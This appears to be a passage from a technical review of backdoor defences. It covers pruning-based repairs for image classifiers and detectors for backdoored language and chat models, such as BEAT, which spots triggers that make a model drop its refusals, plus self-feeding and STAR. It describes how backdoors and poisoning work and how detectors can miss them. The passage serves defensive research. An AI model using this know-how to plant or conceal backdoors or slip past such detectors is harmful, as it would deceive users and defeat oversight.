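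The comparison with the real trigger doesn't cover cases where the search picks the wrong class. The defender would then measure each neuron's contribution to a behaviour the attacker never planted, and might remove healthy neurons. Dong and colleagues' results for B3D show that a patch search can flag the wrong classes even for simple BadNets triggers. Backdoors with many target labels are also a problem, as they are for AEVA.

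Wu and Wang argue that reconstruction has become infeasible for natural, invisible and image-specific triggers, but *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a repair that trains a small set of add-on weights to make the model forget a reconstructed trigger. The trigger was compact enough to remove in about 71% of the settings tested. Triggers that cover the whole image had no compact form, so the repair used ordinary fine-tuning on clean images instead. This works because such triggers overlap with features that also appear in clean images, but it again requires clean data.

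Guan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction is slow and suggest that future work could calculate the Shapley values from clean images alone.

### Working without clean images

The data-free version makes its own pictures with the help of the means and variances stored in the model's batch-normalisation layers. The defender starts with an artificial image $x$ and changes it until it produces similar statistics, by minimising

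$$L(x)=\alpha\,CE(f(x),y)+\beta\,L_{bn}(x)+\gamma\,L_{pr}(x)$$

The cross-entropy loss $CE$ is small when the model assigns the image to a chosen class $y$. $L_{bn}$ measures how far the artificial images' mean and variance are from the stored ones, summed over all the batch-normalisation layers. $L_{pr}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and extreme pixel values, which makes the result look more like a photograph.

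Guan and colleagues argue that a backdoor hardly affects the stored statistics because the attacker poisons few training images. This is plausible at their poisoning rate of 1%, but less so at the 10% common in other tests. Like IBD-PSC, the approach needs a network with batch normalisation.

The artificial pictures still differ from real ones, and pruning with them cost more accuracy at first. Guan and colleagues therefore added what they call mixture mode. They calculate two Shapley values for each neuron, one for its contribution to the ASR and one for its contribution to accuracy. They remove only neurons that rank high for the attack and low for accuracy:

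| Neuron | Value for the ASR | Value for accuracy | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | High | High | No |
| b | High | Low | Yes |
| c | Low | Low | No |

This rule protects the model's ordinary performance, but the backdoor could survive if it relied mainly on neurons like a.

In the three tests they report, it didn't. The table again gives accuracy and ASR in per cent. DeepInspect is an earlier data-free method that recovers training images from the model and uses a generative network to find triggers:

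| Attack and dataset | Before repair | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | Shapley Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 86.5, 100 | 82.5, 56.7 | 48.4, 30.3 | 83.0, 0.9 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 62.1, 100 | 47.1, 27.8 | 53.8, 81.4 | 59.5, 0.9 |
| Trojan, GTSRB | 97.1, 92.1 | 95.2, 2.8 | 84.4, 33.2 | 96.2, 0.1 |

Data-free repair lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for repair with ten real images, though the data-free test used VGG16 instead of VGG11. On the Trojan attack, data-free repair did slightly better than repair with real images in both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), possibly because of mixture mode.

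The table leaves out Fine-Pruning because its printed CIFAR-100 results (35.39% accuracy and 10.19% ASR) are identical to those for CIFAR-10 with one image per class. This is almost certainly a copying error.

### Repairs that don't need a target label

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang, finds suspicious neurons without reconstructing a trigger. They changed each neuron's weights and biases by small factors chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. After these changes, backdoored models made more errors than clean ones and tended to predict the target label even without the trigger. Backdoor neurons are normally inactive on clean images, but a small increase in their weights can activate them.

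ANP gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second term keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance of size $\epsilon$, and so pushes the mask values of sensitive neurons towards zero. ANP then removes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and doesn't retrain the rest.

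With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP cut the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the label-consistent attack. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, and the repair took about four minutes.

ANP becomes unreliable with one image per class. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) found that with ten images, the perturbed model no longer favours the target label. Its errors are spread fairly evenly over the classes, so they don't help identify the backdoor neurons.

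Their own method, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), goes back to searching for a trigger, but without asking which class it leads to. It looks for a single pattern $\Delta$ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, and then learns a mask that makes the network resist it:

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;m\odot\theta),y)+\beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\Delta;m\odot\theta),y)+\gamma\lVert m\rVert_1\Big]$$

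The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each weight in $\theta$, so AWM can weaken part of a neuron without removing all of it. The bound $\tau$ limits the size of the pattern, and the last term pushes the mask values down.

The next table shows accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 with one image per class. The models were ResNet-18 networks with a poisoning rate of 5%. The two Trojan attacks use a square and a watermark, and the last two attacks have nearly invisible triggers:

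| Attack | Before repair | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.8, 97.9 | 60.4, 32.8 | 76.5, 9.0 |
| Trojan, square | 88.3, 99.6 | 68.3, 13.9 | 78.3, 10.7 |
| Trojan, watermark | 88.0, 100 | 50.4, 35.5 | 74.3, 8.7 |
| Invisible, few pixels changed | 88.2, 100 | 63.4, 22.5 | 69.9, 10.2 |
| Invisible, faint overall change | 88.5, 99.9 | 67.1, 76.2 | 76.6, 10.6 |

Chai and Chen include images from the target class when computing the ASR, so an ASR of about 10% means the defence succeeded completely. AWM reached this level on all five attacks. I-BAU, which repairs a model by fine-tuning it against worst-case patterns, left the ASR between 89% and 100%.

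AWM lost 10 to 18 points of accuracy in doing this. Shapley Pruning lost only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which suggests that removing a few well-chosen neurons does less damage. But the two papers used different networks, triggers and poisoning rates, and neither tested the other's method.

Chai and Chen also measured what each part of AWM contributes. With ten images, replacing ANP's removal of whole neurons with soft masks on weights alone lowered the ASR for BadNets from 34% to 10%. Adding the search for a trigger then raised accuracy from 73% to 80%. Adding the penalty on the mask lowered accuracy to 76%, so a defender with so few images might do better without it.

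On a small VGG network with 50 clean images, AWM still left an attack success rate of 45% for the invisible attack that changes few pixels. Chai and Chen didn't test AWM against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Independent tests with few images

A larger comparison is less encouraging about pruning methods. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested 16 repairs against eight attacks, with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. They ran 122,236 experiments across three datasets and four network architectures. They did not test Shapley Pruning.

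As the number of images fell, fine-tuning methods lost more accuracy than pruning methods and were worse at restoring the correct labels of triggered images. ANP kept its accuracy with fewer images, but its median ASR rose. Across all settings, no newer pruning method had better median results than Fine-Pruning, the oldest of them. The pruning method that Dunnett and colleagues call AWN (probably AWM) had a high median ASR, and ANP consistently outperformed it.

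These results conflict with Guan and colleagues' tests, in which Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%. This may be partly because Dunnett and colleagues used at least two images per class and combined results from many settings. Even so, a method that leads in its designers' experiments may not lead on other networks and attacks, so Shapley Pruning still needs a test like Dunnett and colleagues'.

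In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) later proposed a pruning method for small amounts of data that doesn't rely on one fixed patch. It learns a mask that removes the parts of the network suspected of serving the backdoor, and an inverse mask that removes parts needed for ordinary classification. For each clean image, it looks for a separate change that makes the original network and the network under the inverse mask give the same wrong answer. Because the inverse mask removes many of the healthy parts, the change has to work mainly through the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier pruning repairs and still works with limited data.

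The kind of clean data matters as well as the amount. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven repairs using images from the model's own training set, similar unseen images, generated images and images from other sources. Training images preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place. Generated and outside images could help remove the backdoor but lowered accuracy. ANP was less sensitive to the type of data than fine-tuning methods. The tests used 5% of the training set, far more than one image per class, but they suggest that a data-free repair, which relies entirely on generated images, will usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

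Repairing a healthy model as a precaution can lower its accuracy, and the loss grows as clean data gets scarcer. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied repairs to unpoisoned models. Fine-Pruning lowered these models' accuracy by 3.79 points when it had 1% of the clean training data but by only 0.28 points when it had all of it. Shapley Pruning can avoid this loss because it leaves a model alone when no class needs an unusually small patch, provided its outlier test doesn't raise a false alarm.

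## Detecting and repairing at test time from a mixed batch (TTBD)

Shapley Pruning has to reconstruct the trigger because the defender has never seen it. Once a model is in use, though, a defender who stores its recent inputs may have examples of the real trigger mixed in with ordinary images, because an attacker can exploit the backdoor only by sending triggered inputs.

Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, use such a mixture to repair the model, a method they call TTBD (test-time backdoor defence). They released a preprint in 2023 and presented the final version at CVPR 2024. The defender has white-box access and about 100 unlabelled images, some of which carry a trigger, but no clean set. The defender doesn't know which images carry the trigger or what it looks like.

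TTBD first picks out a few images from the batch that probably carry the trigger, then uses them to find and remove the neurons responsible for the backdoor. It repairs the model once, whereas SCALE-UP and TeCo have to test every input for as long as the model is in use. However, the model classifies the batch before it is repaired, so the attack succeeds on the first triggered images unless the defender withholds the predictions.

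### Detection During Pruning

The detector, Detection During Pruning (DDP), removes the neurons that an image activates strongly and checks how many predictions in the whole batch change:

1. Use the batch to estimate each neuron's Shapley value, here its average contribution to the model's accuracy.
2. Run one image through the model and record how strongly it activates each neuron.
3. Remove the neurons that are among the most active for this image and also among those with the lowest Shapley values.
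4. Classify the whole batch again and compute the share of images whose label has changed.
5. Restore the neurons and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next image.
6. Flag the six images with the highest shares.

Because the images have no labels, accuracy in step 1 means agreement with the original model's predictions. Guan and colleagues call the share in step 4 the prediction change score (PCS):

$$PCS(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\{C_x(x_i)\neq C(x_i)\}$$

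Here $n$ is the number of images in the batch, $C(x_i)$ is the original label of image $x_i$, and $C_x(x_i)$ is its label after the defender removes the neurons chosen for image $x$.

A triggered image activates the backdoor neurons. Removing them disables the backdoor for the whole batch, so the other triggered images lose the target label too. Some clean images also change label, because the triggered image activates ordinary neurons as well. A clean image hardly activates the backdoor neurons, so removing its neurons changes mainly clean predictions. In a batch of 90 clean and 10 triggered images, the scores might look like this:

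| Image whose neurons the defender removes | Clean images that change label | Triggered images that change label | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Triggered | 8 | 9 | 0.17 |

A neuron's Shapley value is the same for every image in the batch. It affects an image's score only by limiting which neurons the defender removes for that image. Without this limit, removing the widely used neurons that a clean image activates might change 20 predictions and rank that image above the triggered image in the example.

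The limit doesn't protect the backdoor neurons, because only the ten triggered images depend on them, so the neurons contribute little to accuracy across the batch. In a batch of mostly triggered images, the same neurons would have high Shapley values, and DDP would probably spare them. Guan and colleagues tested batches with at most 20% triggered images.

Guan and colleagues stop removing neurons once the model's accuracy falls below a threshold, so that a general loss of accuracy doesn't inflate the PCS. But they don't give the threshold or explain how they measure accuracy at this point. If they compare the batch's new labels with its original ones, accuracy is 1 − PCS, and all the images that reach the threshold get nearly the same score.

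DDP also takes a lot of computation. To test 100 images, it builds 100 altered networks and runs the whole batch through each, which takes 10,000 predictions, not counting the Shapley estimates. TeCo needs at most 7,600 for the same batch. Guan and colleagues don't report running times.

### Choosing which neurons to remove

The defender treats all the flagged images as triggered and assumes that the labels the original model gave them are the attacker's. The defender then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the ASR on the flagged images and to accuracy on the whole batch, averaging over 40 random orders of removing neurons. Finally, the defender removes the neurons that rank high for the ASR and low for accuracy.

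The data-free version of Shapley Pruning has a similar rule, but in TTBD Guan and colleagues use real triggered images instead of a reconstructed patch and skip the fine-tuning.

They also change how they calculate the contribution to accuracy. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 4 points in half of the orders and raises it by 4 points in the other half. Its ordinary Shapley value is zero, so the neuron looks safe to remove even though it matters in every order. Guan and colleagues therefore average the sizes of the changes and ignore their signs:

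$$\hat\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\big|V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\big|$$

$V$ is the accuracy, $\pi$ is a random removal order, and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons still in the network after the defender removes neuron $i$. The neuron in the example now scores 4 instead of 0. The scores no longer add up to the full network's accuracy, so they aren't strictly Shapley values, but the defender only needs to rank the neurons.

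#### How the repair copes with detection errors

If a flagged image is actually clean, the neurons that recognise its content will seem to help the attack. The ranking for accuracy is meant to protect them. Suppose four of the six flagged images are triggered and two are clean pictures of frogs. For simplicity, the table shows what happens when the defender removes one neuron from the full network:

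| Neuron | Flagged images that change label | Images in the batch that change label |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the backdoor | 4 of 6 | 10 of 100 |
| Recognises shapes in many classes | 2 of 6 | 30 of 100 |
| Recognises only frogs | 2 of 6 | 9 of 100 |

The rule removes the first neuron and keeps the second. Frogs make up about a tenth of the batch, as do triggered images, so the third neuron's ranking for accuracy doesn't prevent its removal. The rule keeps it only if enough other neurons contribute more to the ASR.

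The repair can work with a few triggered images, so the detector doesn't need to find them all. Flagging six out of an expected ten is enough. Fine-tuning the model on the images that DDP didn't flag would be riskier, because at least four triggered images would remain among them, and Guan and colleagues warn that even a very small share can preserve the backdoor.

Tests support the claim that TTBD's repair tolerates detection errors. In a batch of 100 images, five had triggers but six were flagged, so at least one flagged image was clean. TTBD still reduced the average ASR to 2.79% on VGG19.

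Detection still matters a lot. When Guan and colleagues chose the repair images at random, the average ASR on PreActResNet18 was 65.23%, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. When they kept DDP but ranked neurons by activation instead of Shapley value, the ASR was 16.37%, compared with 2.32% for the full method. Much of that difference came from BadNets, which had an ASR of 51.53% under activation ranking.

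### Results on seven attacks

Guan and colleagues tested TTBD on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 images, ten of them triggered. The attackers had poisoned 1% of the training data, or 10% where the attack didn't work at the lower rate. One of the seven attacks is new here: SIG adds faint stripes to training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after repair, using either TeCo or DDP to find the triggered images:

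| Attack | PreActResNet18, before | With TeCo | With DDP | VGG19, before | With TeCo | With DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.22 | 1.17 | 2.51 | 84.45 | 84.97 | 1.63 |
| Blend | 94.88 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 88.31 | 89.73 | 4.81 |
| SIG | 91.47 | 2.17 | 2.77 | 82.93 | 83.95 | 2.64 |
| LF | 86.74 | 2.05 | 2.72 | 93.43 | 88.18 | 1.68 |
| WaNet | 89.91 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 85.63 | 1.38 | 1.82 |
| Input-aware | 90.61 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 71.79 | 20.30 | 3.92 |
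| ISSBA | 73.44 | 0.17 | 3.28 | 91.28 | 90.63 | 1.98 |
| Average | 88.18 | 1.55 | 2.32 | 85.40 | 65.59 | 2.64 |

On PreActResNet18, clean accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67% with DDP and to 89.35% with TeCo. On VGG19 with DDP, it fell from 89.88% to 87.57%.

Fine-Pruning and ANP each had 5% of the clean training images in these tests. On PreActResNet18, Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 66.09% and ANP left 12.65%. TTBD therefore did better without any clean data, though it had examples of the trigger, which the other two lacked. ANP couldn't run on VGG19 because it needed batch-normalisation layers.

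Guan and colleagues also ran Shapley Pruning against five of the attacks on PreActResNet18. It reduced the ASR to 2.44% for BadNets and 1.70% for WaNet but left it at 89% or more for Blend, SIG and LF. The original paper on Shapley Pruning did not test these three attacks, whose triggers cover the whole image. Guan and He, who worked on both methods, attribute the failures to inaccurate trigger reconstruction. The good result on WaNet agrees with the original paper, but the three failures make it look more like an exception.

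TTBD also worked on larger tasks and on DenseNet161, another convolutional network. Each cell shows average clean accuracy followed by average ASR, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Attacks | Before repair | With TeCo | With DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161 | 5 | 83.65, 88.28 | 77.06, 30.98 | 80.00, 3.53 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | 5 | 67.83, 91.51 | 64.63, 13.86 | 65.18, 1.88 |
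| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet18 | 6 | 54.31, 99.01 | 50.96, 2.12 | 50.12, 2.11 |

Some accuracy losses were larger than the averages. On Tiny ImageNet, repair with DDP after the input-aware attack reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 47.63%. Guan and colleagues suggest that networks trained on this dataset have fewer spare neurons, and that some fine-tuning on clean images would restore the accuracy, but a defender in TTBD's setting has no clean images.

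### Why the choice of detector matters

On VGG19, TeCo had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The repair used TeCo's ten highest-scoring images, so at chance level only one of them would contain the trigger on average. TTBD with TeCo then failed completely against five of the seven attacks.

A low poisoning rate in training doesn't explain the failure. LF and ISSBA poisoned 10% of the training data on VGG19, the same rate as in TeCo's original tests, and both survived the repair. Liu and colleagues had not tested TeCo on a VGG network, so their results could not have revealed the problem. Guan and colleagues describe TeCo as sensitive to the architecture but don't explain why VGG causes the problem.

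TeCo also struggles on networks other than VGG. On DenseNet161, the repair with TeCo left the ASR of SIG at 98.70% and that of BadNets at 34.28%. On PreActResNet18, it did well on CIFAR-10 but left SIG at 62.93% on CIFAR-100. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of only 0.578 for TeCo on a YOLO network. This is weaker evidence about the architecture because the task is different: YOLO locates objects in a picture as well as naming them.

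### Few triggered images, or none

The size of the batch matters little as long as it contains several triggered images. When 10% of the images were triggered, TTBD with DDP reduced the average ASR on VGG19 to 2.62% with 50 images and 2.06% with 200. With 100 images, raising the triggered share to 20% gave an ASR of 1.74%.

An attacker who wants to avoid attention will send triggered images less often. Guan and colleagues tested a rate of 1%, at which some batches contained no triggered images. They pooled 20 batches, giving about 20 triggered images among 2,000, and used DDP and TeCo together. On PreActResNet18, the average ASR fell from 88.18% to 5.70%, but accuracy also fell, from 92.31% to 84.50%. Against ISSBA, accuracy fell by nearly 12 points.

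Pooling provides more triggered images for the repair but doesn't increase their share of the data. At 1%, disabling the backdoor can add at most 0.01 to an image's PCS, which ordinary differences between clean images could easily hide. This may be why Guan and colleagues added TeCo. They used only a network where TeCo works, so the test doesn't show what would happen on VGG19. If one input in a thousand were triggered, a defender would need 20,000 images to collect the same number of triggered images.

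Guan and colleagues didn't test a batch or pool with no triggered images. DDP has no threshold for deciding that a batch is clean, so it would still flag six images, and the repair would remove neurons that help classify them. The same would happen with a model that never had a backdoor. The closest evidence is the test with randomly chosen images, where accuracy fell by 8.6 points, although those batches did contain triggered images.

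Other repair methods have damaged unpoisoned models. Xu and colleagues applied RNP, another pruning method, to 60 such models. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original for 23 of them but fell by up to 74 points for others. A different method, NPD, made three unpoisoned models respond to a trigger absent from their training data.

A defender could guard against this by first running a model-level test, and also by checking the labels of the flagged images. If the backdoor has one target label, most of the flagged images should share it, so six images with six different labels would suggest that DDP has found nothing. Guan and colleagues didn't try either precaution with TTBD.

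They also did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could plant two backdoors that rely on different neurons and use only one at first. The stored images would then contain no example of the second trigger, so the repair might leave that backdoor intact.

All the labels in TTBD come from the suspect model itself. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) proposes checking predictions with a separate model that the attacker hasn't touched, such as CLIP or Qwen-VL, which are trained on large collections of images and text. This avoids relying on a compromised model's own behaviour, but such general models do worse on specialised images, so when the two models disagree, the general model may be the one that is wrong.

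## Defences for text, audio and generated images

SCALE-UP can multiply pixel values because they measure brightness. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token's number only marks its place in a list. If "frog" is token 4,000, multiplying by 3 gives token 12,000, which could be any word. A defender who has the weights could enlarge the vectors that represent words inside the model, but one limited to sending text can only remove, replace or add words.

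Like a picture, a speech recording is a series of numbers, so a defender can change it by turning up the volume. However, many speech models first adjust every recording to the same volume, which cancels the change. Text-to-image models take a sentence and return a picture, so a defender has no label to compare before and after changing the input.

The triggers differ as well. In text, a trigger can be a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a Biblical style or an unusual sentence structure. In audio, it can be a faint tone, the echo of a particular room or an emotional way of speaking. Deleting one word may disable a rare-word trigger, but it won't remove a style.

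### Masking words (MDP)

In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, Xi and colleagues (2023) designed masking-differential prompting (MDP), a detector for a user who downloads a language model and has only 16 labelled examples per class. The model classifies text by filling in a blank. To classify a film review, the user adds "the movie is" and a blank, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "great" and "terrible".

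MDP uses the few labelled examples as reference points:

1. For each example, record the probability of every word in the vocabulary for the blank.
2. Do the same for the suspect text, and measure its Kullback–Leibler divergence from each example.
3. Hide a random word of the suspect text and measure the divergences again.
4. Compare the two rankings of the examples from nearest to farthest, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
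5. Repeat with other hidden words, and flag the text if the correlation varies more than a threshold allows.

Suppose two four-word reviews give these correlations, and the first word of the triggered review is "cf":

| Review | Word 1 hidden | Word 2 hidden | Word 3 hidden | Word 4 hidden | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Triggered | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

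MDP hides words in a text one at a time and flags the text if its predictions vary unusually. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags the input if its predictions are unusually stable. Both methods assume that the trigger dominates the prediction. Hiding each word in turn eventually hides the trigger, which changes the prediction, whereas an overlaid picture usually leaves a corner patch visible, so the prediction stays the same.

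Xi and colleagues prove that this creates a dilemma for the attacker in a simplified case, with one trigger word among $n$ words, a two-word vocabulary and a single reference example. If hiding the trigger changes the divergence by $g$ compared with hiding any other word, the standard deviation over all $n$ choices is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}\,g$$

To evade detection, the attacker must keep this below the threshold, which limits how strongly the trigger can affect the prediction. The formula also suggests that MDP is weaker on long texts. The factor before $g$ is 0.24 for a 16-word text and 0.10 for a 100-word text, so a trigger in a longer text can have a larger effect before MDP flags it. The texts in the experiments averaged 10 to 24 words.

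Xi and colleagues tested five attacks on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five sentence-classification datasets. They compared MDP with a text version of STRIP and two other detectors. ONION looks for words that make a sentence much more surprising to a language model. RAP inserts a trigger of the defender's own and looks for texts whose prediction hardly changes. The table shows the average share of triggered texts that each detector missed, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of the clean training examples:

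| Attack | STRIP | ONION | RAP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (rare words) | 80% | 21% | 45% | 5% |
| AddSent (a fixed sentence) | 72% | 31% | 48% | 7% |
| LWP (word combinations, early layers poisoned) | 94% | 17% | 49% | 5% |
| EP (changed vectors for the trigger words) | 82% | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| SOS (several words that must occur together) | 77% | 55% | 52% | 2% |

Xi and colleagues write that MDP missed the fewest triggered texts in every test, but ONION missed fewer in 3 of the 25. STRIP did poorly partly because its text version swaps in words from other examples, and 16 examples per class provide few words to choose from.

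MDP needs more access than a prediction service usually gives. When Xi and colleagues used the variation in the model's confidence instead of the comparison with reference examples, MDP missed 56% of LWP texts on one film-review dataset, up from 5%. The main results also depend on a prompt of artificial tokens, which the user tunes with the model's gradients so that masking affects clean texts less. With a prompt in ordinary words, MDP missed 23% of BadNets texts on a second review dataset, up from 6%.

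### Clean examples in the prompt

A user with only query access can try to correct the model's answers instead of looking for triggers. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, put a few correctly labelled examples in front of every query. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, and the researchers expected the examples to outweigh the trigger's effect. The user doesn't have to check the examples for triggers, as long as the labels are right.

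They tried random examples, examples similar to the query, and random examples with a short explanation of each label, which ChatGPT had written. The main tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a poisoning rate of 10% and five examples per class. The next table gives the ASR in per cent for two tasks, judging film reviews and sorting questions by type. Back-translation, the comparison method, translates the query into Chinese and back to destroy the trigger:

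| Trigger | Reviews, no defence | Back-translation | Explained examples | Questions, no defence | Back-translation | Explained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1 | 29.0 | 10.3 | 99.2 | 48.3 | 12.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 100 | 76.2 | 0.2 |
| Biblical style | 69.1 | 31.4 | 27.6 | 52.3 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| Sentence structure | 100 | 33.8 | 40.5 | 100 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

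The examples nearly eliminated three of the four backdoors in the question task. On film reviews, they did better than back-translation against the rare word and the Biblical style but worse against the other two triggers. The fixed sentence still triggered the backdoor more than half of the time. Examples similar to the query did worse than random ones against all four attacks on reviews.

On clean inputs, the method hardly changed accuracy on reviews, but accuracy on questions fell by 7 to 9 percentage points with explained examples. The method also makes each query longer and therefore more expensive.

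Both methods belong to an earlier period, when researchers mostly tested small models on classification tasks. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise three methods from 2025 that cover newer models or free-form answers:

- BAIT tests a whole model by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, the first word of that output makes the following words very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT had an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, but it needs word probabilities.
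- Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It needs only text, and caught 79–95% of triggered inputs, but its false positive rate reached 60% on mathematical questions.
- ICLScan puts a few examples of a new backdoor in the prompt, among mostly correct ones. A backdoored model picks up the second backdoor easily, whereas a clean model follows the majority. ICLScan needs 10 to 20 queries and made almost no errors in its own tests, but the defender must know what kind of output the attacker wants.

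### Lost refusals in chat models (BEAT)

A backdoored chat model may have no target label. An attacker can train it to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply with any of them when the trigger is present. The harmful answers vary with the request, so a test for one fixed output would miss this backdoor.

BEAT, from *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether an input stops the model from refusing. The defender chooses a harmful question that the model normally refuses, called the probe, attaches the suspect input to it, and checks whether the refusal changes. Suppose the model refuses the probe alone in all ten tries. It still refuses nine times out of ten with a request for a soup recipe attached, but only once with a triggered input attached, so the defender would flag the triggered input.

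SCALE-UP alters the suspect input, whereas BEAT adds the intact input to a probe question and checks whether the model's answer differs from the usual one, which the defender already knows. BEAT needs only the model's text replies, and the same probe question works whatever the attacker asks for.

BEAT could miss a backdoor that makes a model write faulty code, because such a backdoor might not affect the model's refusals. BEAT could also raise an alarm on a model with no backdoor if the input contains a jailbreak, which is text written to get round any model's refusals, though a defender would probably want to block that too.

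### Feeding outputs back as inputs

BEAT needs a suspect input, but someone who has just downloaded a chat model may want to test it before using it. Hasan and Hossain's method, self-feeding, sends the model an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next message for up to ten steps. The model has no memory of earlier steps. If any reply contains recognisably malicious output, the defender rejects the model.

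They fine-tuned six open-weight models on 2,000 examples, of which 1,600 contained a backdoor. Each backdoor example paired a request such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack category, which stood in for real malicious output. They then started chains from 20 ordinary messages and compared them with sending each message ten times:

| Model | Parameters | Self-feeding: messages that exposed the backdoor | Repetition: messages that exposed it | Self-feeding: false alarms on the clean model |
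|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 billion | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Self-feeding exposed five of the six backdoored models, although only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. A defender needs just one success per model. If each starting message succeeds independently with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

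$$1-(1-\pi)^{20}$$

This is 64% for $\pi=0.05$ and 99% for $\pi=0.20$.

False alarms add up in the same way. Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised a false alarm, a rate of 1.7%, which gives a 29% chance of rejecting a clean model under the same formula. In the experiment, self-feeding would have rejected one of the six clean models, Llama 3.2, which raised more alarms than its backdoored version. Both false alarms came from harmless mentions of surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have removed them and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain chose this limit after seeing the results.

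Mistral's chain shows why the method works. It began with "What is Python?" and soon consisted of repeated offers to help. At step 8, the model wrote that it needed database credentials, and at step 9 it answered this request with the malicious output. When the model receives its own reply as a user message, it tends to continue with something a user would write. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of the users' messages were triggers.

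This makes the result hard to apply to realistic attacks. Hasan and Hossain cite typical poisoning rates of 1–3% and say that self-feeding could work much less well at such rates. Their triggers were also ordinary requests, which a chat can drift towards, whereas a model is far less likely to produce a secret rare word by chance. The defender must also recognise malicious output, which was easy in these tests because the backdoors produced fixed category names.

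### Unlikely chains of reasoning (STAR)

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker puts manipulated instructions or worked examples in the prompt, for instance through a third-party prompting service, to lead the model through plausible steps to a wrong answer. STAR therefore detects a trigger in the prompt rather than a backdoor in the model. It needs the probability of every word the model writes, so it suits model providers better than ordinary customers.

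For each word $r_t$ of the reasoning, STAR compares its probability with and without the prompt $x$:

$$s_t=\log P(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})-\log P(r_t\mid r_{<t})$$

Manipulated reasoning should be unlikely without the prompt that forces it, which makes $s_t$ large. STAR skips the first ten words, then keeps a running total that adds $s_t-2$ for each word and never falls below zero. It flags the input if the total exceeds 8.5. For example, $s_t$ values of 5, 4, 1, 6 and 5 give totals of 3, 5, 4, 8 and 11, so STAR would flag the input at the fifth of these words.

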